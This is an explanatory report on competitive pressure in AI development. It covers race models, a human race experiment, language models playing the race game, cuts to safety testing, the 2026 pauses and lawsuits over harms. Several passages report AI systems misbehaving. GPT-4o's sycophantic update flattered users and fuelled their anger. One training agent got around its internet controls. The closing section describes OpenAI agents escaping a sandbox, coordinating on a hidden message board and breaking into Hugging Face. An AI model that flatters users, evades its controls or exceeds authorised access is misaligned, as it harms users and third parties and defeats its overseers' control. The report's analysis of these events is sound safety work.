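Two firms race over many rounds, and each chooses to play safe or unsafe in every round. Safe play costs 1, while unsafe play costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The firms share sales worth 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins a prize of 10,000. A firm that plays unsafe may be caught, in which case it earns nothing that round. It may also suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and this risk grows with the share of rounds in which it has played unsafe.

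Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 firms that tend to imitate those that earn more, and calculated which strategies would spread. In the simulation, some firms always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

The answer depends on how long the race is. With 100 rounds, the prize works out at 100 per round, so sales of 4 hardly matter. Write *v* for the speed of an unsafe firm relative to a safe one, and *r* for the risk of a setback if a firm always plays unsafe. Two unsafe firms share the prize *v* times as soon as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *r*. Han and colleagues measured earnings per round, so an earlier prize counts for more. Safe play is better for the pair when 1 > *v*(1 − *r*), or

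*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

With *v* at 1.5, this means a setback risk above 33%.

Safe play needs a much higher risk before it spreads. Suppose that a firm is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it plays safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner, unless it suffers a setback. Safe play earns more only when

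*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

or above 78%.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, firms race unsafely even though they would all earn more by playing safe, so rules that enforce safety make them better off. Above 78%, rules don't change firms' behavior because they are already careful. Below 33%, rules reduce earnings by slowing firms down. As more than two firms compete, the upper boundary rises until firms never choose safety on their own, because one unsafe firm can beat all the careful ones.

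Occasional detection does little to deter risk-taking in a short race. A firm that is caught loses at most 4 in sales, while the prize is worth 100 per round. The results for short races stayed the same even when Han and colleagues made a detected firm lose its sales in every later round.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so firms depend mainly on their sales. Being caught playing unsafe now hurts them, and firms that copy their rivals can punish unsafe play for a long time. Firms can therefore become too cautious for their own good. Two safe firms earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe firms that escape detection earn 2 each, so unsafe play is better for the pair if the setback risk is below 50%, but firms still choose safety at some risks below that level. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators in this situation should monitor less and encourage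 faster, riskier work.

That advice is an unsafe basis for policy, because "welfare" in this model means the average earnings of the competing firms. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which a setback hurts the other competitors, but they left out harm to anyone outside the race. Counting that harm would lower the level of risk at which safety rules start to help. The finding about detection does not depend on this omission. Fines based on current sales do little to deter a firm that expects an enormous prize soon.

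### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race online. The 340 participants who finished it played in pairs, each acting as a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. In each round, players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players won 50 each.

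Only a winner or tied winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% that the researchers set for each race. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds no matter how it had played.

Under these rules, choosing Unsafe even once is very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, its risk of a setback is only 10%, so it can expect about 99, while its rival gets less than 9. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

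Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, people seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than in the riskier versions, although a figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

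The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In one of the paper's simpler analyses, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits Askell and colleagues' account of how cuts spread from one firm to the next.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result only just reached statistical significance in one analysis and fell short in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han ran all these analyses of rivals' moves and race position after their original predictions had failed, and they warned against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

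The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A version in which some people developed the technology alone would test that directly.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, with the same model playing both companies in each race, and compared the results with the human data from the earlier experiment. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

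The models also reacted differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time at 10% and 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level. Choices varied much more between people than between repeated runs of the same model.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models' safety. When Pham and colleagues changed only a short description of each company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may also have misunderstood the game. The researchers' main test of understanding used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the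 race only 22% of the time.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. But the payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so this is poor evidence against the prediction that more competitors mean more risk.

### How real firms may differ

All these models and experiments give a large reward to whoever is ahead when the race ends. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI development would necessarily have a finish line, and pointed out that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers and learn from their mistakes. The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed frequently since 2024, and no lead has ended the contest, which supports their doubt. This looks more like Han and colleagues' long race than their short one. Without a finish line,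 firms would still have some reason to hurry, because a brief lead can win customers, but they would have much less reason to accept a serious risk of disaster.

But managers' beliefs about the race may matter more than what the race is actually like. An executive who expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that nobody can catch the leader will behave as if the race were short and the prize enormous, and she might do so even if she is wrong.

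The trade-off between speed and safety is less strict in practice than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Askell and colleagues assumed only that safety work adds less to speed than other uses of the same money. Some safety work, such as reducing invented answers, also helps to sell a product. A firm under competitive pressure would protect that work and cut safety work that customers do not notice, so its total spending on safety could rise while the public became less safe.

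Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. In reality the firm that caused it might survive, or its rivals might profit. Suppose, in their earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that a winner that caused a disaster still kept half the value of winning, while the loser got nothing. The runner-up would then always gain by undercutting the leader on safety if it could, so the leader could stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower, and the risk of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. If the disaster instead ruined the winner and the runner-up took over the whole market, the runner-up would be more willing to let a careless leader fail. The leader could then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%.

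## Have AI companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

In theory, a company cuts its precautions when a rival gets close. Showing that an AI company has done so requires evidence that it did less safety work and that a rival was the reason, and outsiders struggle to establish either. Companies decide what to publish about their testing, and a test that takes half as long may just run on better software. Most of the evidence comes from employees who talked to journalists and from the companies' own written rules. In 2026 several companies announced that they had slowed down, which is evidence against such cuts.

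### The rush after ChatGPT

Google and Meta were cautious with chatbots in 2022, partly because they feared embarrassment. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after users provoked it into racist posts. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that summarised scientific research, after three days of criticism in November 2022. Three months before ChatGPT, the company had also released a chatbot called Blenderbot, which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said was boring "because it was made safe".

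The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* drew on interviews in January 2023 with six current and former Google and Meta employees, some of them anonymous, who described growing pressure to move faster. One said that Meta staff had written memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products. The article also cited a New York Times report that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms.

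The green lane is good evidence that Google planned quicker safety reviews in response to a rival, but weaker evidence of what it stopped checking, because a company can shorten a review by cutting paperwork as well as tests. Google's spokeswoman said that it still tested its technology internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe". Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, said that the company wanted efficient reviews but that its priority was to make the right decisions.

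Some Google employees thought the old review process had mostly protected the company from bad publicity. If so, the public lost less from a faster review than it might seem. Gebru also doubted that Google's earlier caution reflected much concern for safety. She told the newspaper that the people who warned about harms had never had power at Google, and that the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT may have given Google that reason by threatening its core business.

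Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023), published in Bloomberg a month later, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to release it. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation in which her staff concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior managers had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate. This is more direct evidence than the green lane, since it concerns a specific warning about one product. But companies also overrule internal objections when no rival is pressing them, as Google did with Gebru's paper.

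Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March it eliminated its ethics and society team, whose job was to turn the company's principles for responsible AI into product designs. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting after the reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed".

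A recording is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, and Montgomery linked what happened to the team to haste. But the October cut came before ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft was trying to get ahead, so a rival's success with chatbots can't explain it. The final cut was also part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall spending on such work.

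Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the period as "toxic competition" and a race to the bottom. The evidence from 2023 supports "toxic competition" better than it supports a race to the bottom. Google and Microsoft hurried, and people inside both companies objected, but nobody outside them could measure how much less careful they had become.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine new models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of the model o3 had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were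 found only two months into testing.

OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI did not claim that the tests took as long as before. Automation can replace a lot of human effort, and a new model that closely resembles its predecessor may need less study. But automated tests check for problems that someone already knows how to describe, so they would be a poor substitute for the two months it took to discover what GPT-4 could do. Testing time very likely fell sharply, since eight sources agree that it did. It is less certain that the tests also became worse, because neither the sources nor OpenAI published a comparison of what the old and new tests found.

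On 25 March 2025, Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google's Tulsee Doshi said that the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. The delay meant that millions of people could use the model before outsiders could read about the tests. This makes cuts to safety work harder to detect, though it doesn't prove that Google cut any tests. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise to governments to be open about its safety testing. Google said that it was keeping its commitments.

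Companies may also test a model too late to protect their own staff and systems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after employees had been using the model widely for a period. This internal use can also cause harm, because employees give AI agents access to the company's code and computers.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Written rules are better evidence of motive than anonymous interviews, because companies sometimes say in them that a rival's behaviour will affect their own. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase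 the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

One reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects few people by withholding the same help. But a second dangerous model may still add to the harm, especially if it is cheaper or easier to use. The condition also depends on the least careful frontier company, so a single laggard could give every other company an excuse to be less careful. OpenAI would itself decide whether it had kept its promises.

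Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version provides for delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

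Anthropic's promise to pause now applies only when it is comfortably ahead. It reasons that a pause by one careful company might put a less careful one in front. But recent leads at the frontier have been short, so the condition will rarely be met and the promise means little.

Meta and Google DeepMind, which develops Google's AI models, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The evidence for that influence is weak, since OpenAI adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's change. But the sequence fits the theory that each company's cuts make it easier for the next company to justify its own.

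### What independent reviewers found

The index is the newest broad rating of how the companies behave. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether its staff can safely report problems. Seven academics and policy experts graded the areas they knew best. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

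The table shows some of the results. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. "Safety frameworks" covers the quality of a company's written rules, and "existential safety" covers its preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
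| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Same |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Same |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | Up |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | Same |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | Down |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | New |

Of the eight companies graded previously, four received a lower grade and one received a higher grade. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+.

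Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on both capability and safety grades, which does not fit the simple view that the companies racing hardest are the least safe. Companies that are further behind may cut more corners to catch up, as some race models predict. But the leaders also have more money and staff, and the four lowest-rated companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. Mistral, a French company that came last in the ranking, objected that the method does not suit its open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

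The institute has a position in this debate. It called for a pause in 2023, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff" in a statement accompanying the index, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it publishes the grades to create reputational pressure against incentives that may favour profit over safety. It chose the indicators and published the evidence it gave the reviewers, but the reviewers set the grades.

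The index's more specific findings are less subjective. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it would help people cause harm. Reviewers found almost no truly independent checks of the companies' safety evaluations. OpenAI's leadership can override its own safety advisory group, and xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release. The index provides little evidence that competition caused these serious gaps, which could also exist in an industry with only one company.

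### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several companies slowed their own work in 2026, when the race was closer than ever, so competitive pressure does not always keep companies from slowing down. These decisions are stronger evidence against a race to the bottom if the companies gave up a lot, acted voluntarily, and acted before something went wrong.

The longest delay was to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In April Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, and in June it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as reported in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic made the decision voluntarily,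 months before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computers. The delay is the best single piece of evidence that a frontier company will give up part of a lead for safety, although only Amodei has estimated how much of its lead Anthropic lost.

OpenAI paused some of its AI work after accidents. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In September an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. No regulator had ordered these pauses, but by then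 the company had a lot to lose from another break-in.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a finished product two days before Google announced a new frontier model. The loss was smaller than it first appeared, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later and matched Anthropic on Epoch AI's index.

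Anthropic also paused some training during the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic itself described a narrower pause, saying it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and halted outside tests of hacking ability. Like OpenAI's August pause, this was a response to failures that had already happened.

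### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic's latest delay was different, at least by the company's account, because no incident prompted it. In November 2026 the company put off pretraining its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model behaves as people intend. He said of the delay that "we undertook it proactively", in a passage quoted by The National.

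But four months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Even if no new incident caused the delay, the summer's failures had given the company good reason to improve its security, so it is hard to call the delay a precaution taken before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic did make some sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities and on running models to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Its revenue depends heavily on releasing new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than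 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all." METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At double the pace, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

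Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't prove that they welcomed it. Tech Trenches pointed out that a major stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, probably the same one.

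Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so nobody could confirm the delay. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a company that invents a delay in a prospectus risks being sued, and Anthropic disclosed this one as bad news for investors before Amodei presented it as responsible leadership. Outside evaluators who now work inside the company could in principle check the dates and, more importantly, whether the security work was finished before training began.

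Anthropic argues for slowing down, but competition limits how far it will do so alone. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, but Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. If he believes the longer wait is safer, Anthropic is accepting less safety than it would if its rivals had to wait too. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since Amodei describes the 14-day rule as an experiment, but the gap is still the clearest numerical sign of how much competition may be reducing caution.

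Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that commercial competition creates a "very real" race to the bottom, but argues that good practice spreads too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since the companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei names no practice that a rival adopted for this reason, and he has an obvious interest in readers believing the claim. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence over others and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the strategy adds to the competitive pressure it is meant to reduce.

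### Competition and quality in other fields

None of these cases shows what the same company would have done without rivals. Researchers can study the effect of competition better in fields with thousands of comparable decisions and an objective measure of quality.

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) examines structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends another month improving its work risks losing that credit. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records technical measures of each structure's quality.

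Hill and Stein estimated how scientifically valuable each structure looked before anyone had solved it. More promising structures attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. Important molecules might also be harder to study, so this pattern alone does not prove that competition lowered quality. Hill and Stein therefore looked at scientists in large, publicly funded projects whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a structure's promise and haste or poor quality was weaker, whereas difficulty alone should have affected both groups equally.

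Vehicle testing is closer to the problem of public safety, because lenient tests harm people other than the garage and its customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state required the tests in order to limit air pollution, but drivers mostly wanted to pass. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The law limited what garages could charge, so they had little scope to compete on price and competed on leniency instead.

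The biology study supports the claim that people who race to be first will sacrifice quality, even in a profession that prizes accuracy. But a rushed protein structure is rarely dangerous, and another team can improve it later. An AI company that causes a serious accident may face lawsuits and lose customers, which should make it more careful than a biologist racing to publish, but it may also have far more to gain from winning. We therefore can't infer the size of the effect in AI from its size in biology.

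The garages are more like AI evaluators than AI developers. Drivers could choose who tested their cars, just as AI companies usually choose who tests their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also offer to pay their outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute. If more evaluators compete for this work, companies will be able to favour the lenient ones, as New York's drivers did. A regulator could remove that choice by assigning evaluators to companies.

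## What harm to the public can be traced to haste?

A harm can be blamed on competition only if the company rushed the product or its testing, a rival caused the rush, and more time would have prevented the harm. All three need to be shown because a rushed product may hurt nobody, and products can also hurt people for reasons unrelated to rivals.

The most serious publicly documented harms are suicides among people who had confided in ChatGPT, and break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. No case has a proven "yes" to all three questions.

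| Case | Did the company hurry? | Did a rival cause it? | Would more time have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and later suicides | Probably | Alleged | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Probably | Suspected | Very likely |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Admitted in part | Unknown | Possibly |
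| Meta's test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
| Google's test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the main model behind ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. Lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that Sam Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI to launch the day before. They claim the company therefore compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that, according to the complaints, OpenAI's own preparedness team later acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed".

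In July 2024, before the lawsuits, The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* cited a Washington Post report in which an anonymous source said that OpenAI had rushed its tests and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The source was not trying to win a lawsuit, so OpenAI probably did rush. The evidence that it rushed because of Google is weaker. The dates fit, but a company can time a launch to upstage a rival without cutting its tests, and the claim that Altman gave the order for this reason comes from the plaintiffs.

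It is even harder to say what longer testing would have found. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It also tested answers to questions about suicide, but the deaths in the lawsuits followed months of private conversation. More weeks of the same tests might not have revealed how such a conversation could affect a vulnerable person. OpenAI said it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, so it had not made that use a primary focus.

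### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI saw the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake. Training rewards a chatbot for answers that score well, and for this update OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

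The update then passed its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. OpenAI said this was "the wrong call" and that it would add a test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

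OpenAI's account mentions neither a deadline nor a rival. More time might have helped if the company had used it to build the missing test or look into the testers' doubts. But a longer trial that measured only how much users liked the model would probably have led to the same decision.

Competition may still have mattered in another way. A company competing for users has good reason to build what they rate highly, even when it is in no hurry. If users' approval is a poor guide to their welfare, that incentive can make a product worse. A rule that gave companies more time for testing would not remove the incentive.

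### The lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They say the chatbot gave their son detailed instructions and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous product to market "to try to win the AI race".

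The withdrawn update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it almost two weeks after he died. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may have had a milder form of the same fault. However, OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and his death to study how people used the model and correct it, so a hurried launch is at most part of the explanation.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people close to him had ignored his pleas for help. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service, which forbid users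 to ask for advice about self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reported Edelson's reply that Adam had used the chatbot in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

One side can cite the hundred or more referrals as evidence that a safeguard was working, and the other as evidence that the system kept detecting the danger and continuing the conversation. The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check which side describes them more fairly.

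Other families have made similar claims. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered California courts to handle a group of cases together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, while The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counted 12. The order, reproduced in Reason (2026), paused discovery motions and challenges to the complaints. By June the group had grown to at least 18 lawsuits, and Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of hiding safety risks while marketing ChatGPT to children. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

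Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits claim that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate on the ground that his mother's estate was already suing in state court. If the claims are true, Adams's death is an externality, since she had no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT.

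Neither the January order nor the April ruling decided whether OpenAI was at fault. A jury may never decide whether OpenAI hurried because of Google. It could accept OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT did not cause a death without considering how long the tests took, or find the product defective without considering why it was defective. The trials would still be valuable because plaintiffs can demand internal emails that researchers and journalists rarely see.

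Several of the complaints also describe failures that a later launch might not have prevented. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old from Montreal, expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025, according to her mother's suit. That period began four months before GPT-4o was released. In another group of cases, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to warn Canadian police about a user who later carried out a shooting. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. That decision concerned how to respond to a known danger rather than how quickly to release a model.

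### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased models could hack. It ran them without the safeguards used in its public products, inside a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform has more than 18 million users.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and took some private data and login credentials. They also broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

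In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal". He runs a competitor and was using the incident to argue for slower development, so he had little reason to play down the damage.

OpenAI had several warnings. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues put together a timeline from the published reports:

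- **26 May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody stopped the work.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff advised that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** Another alert showed that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. The company made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
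- **10–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.
- **20 July:** OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it. It found the last active copy still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

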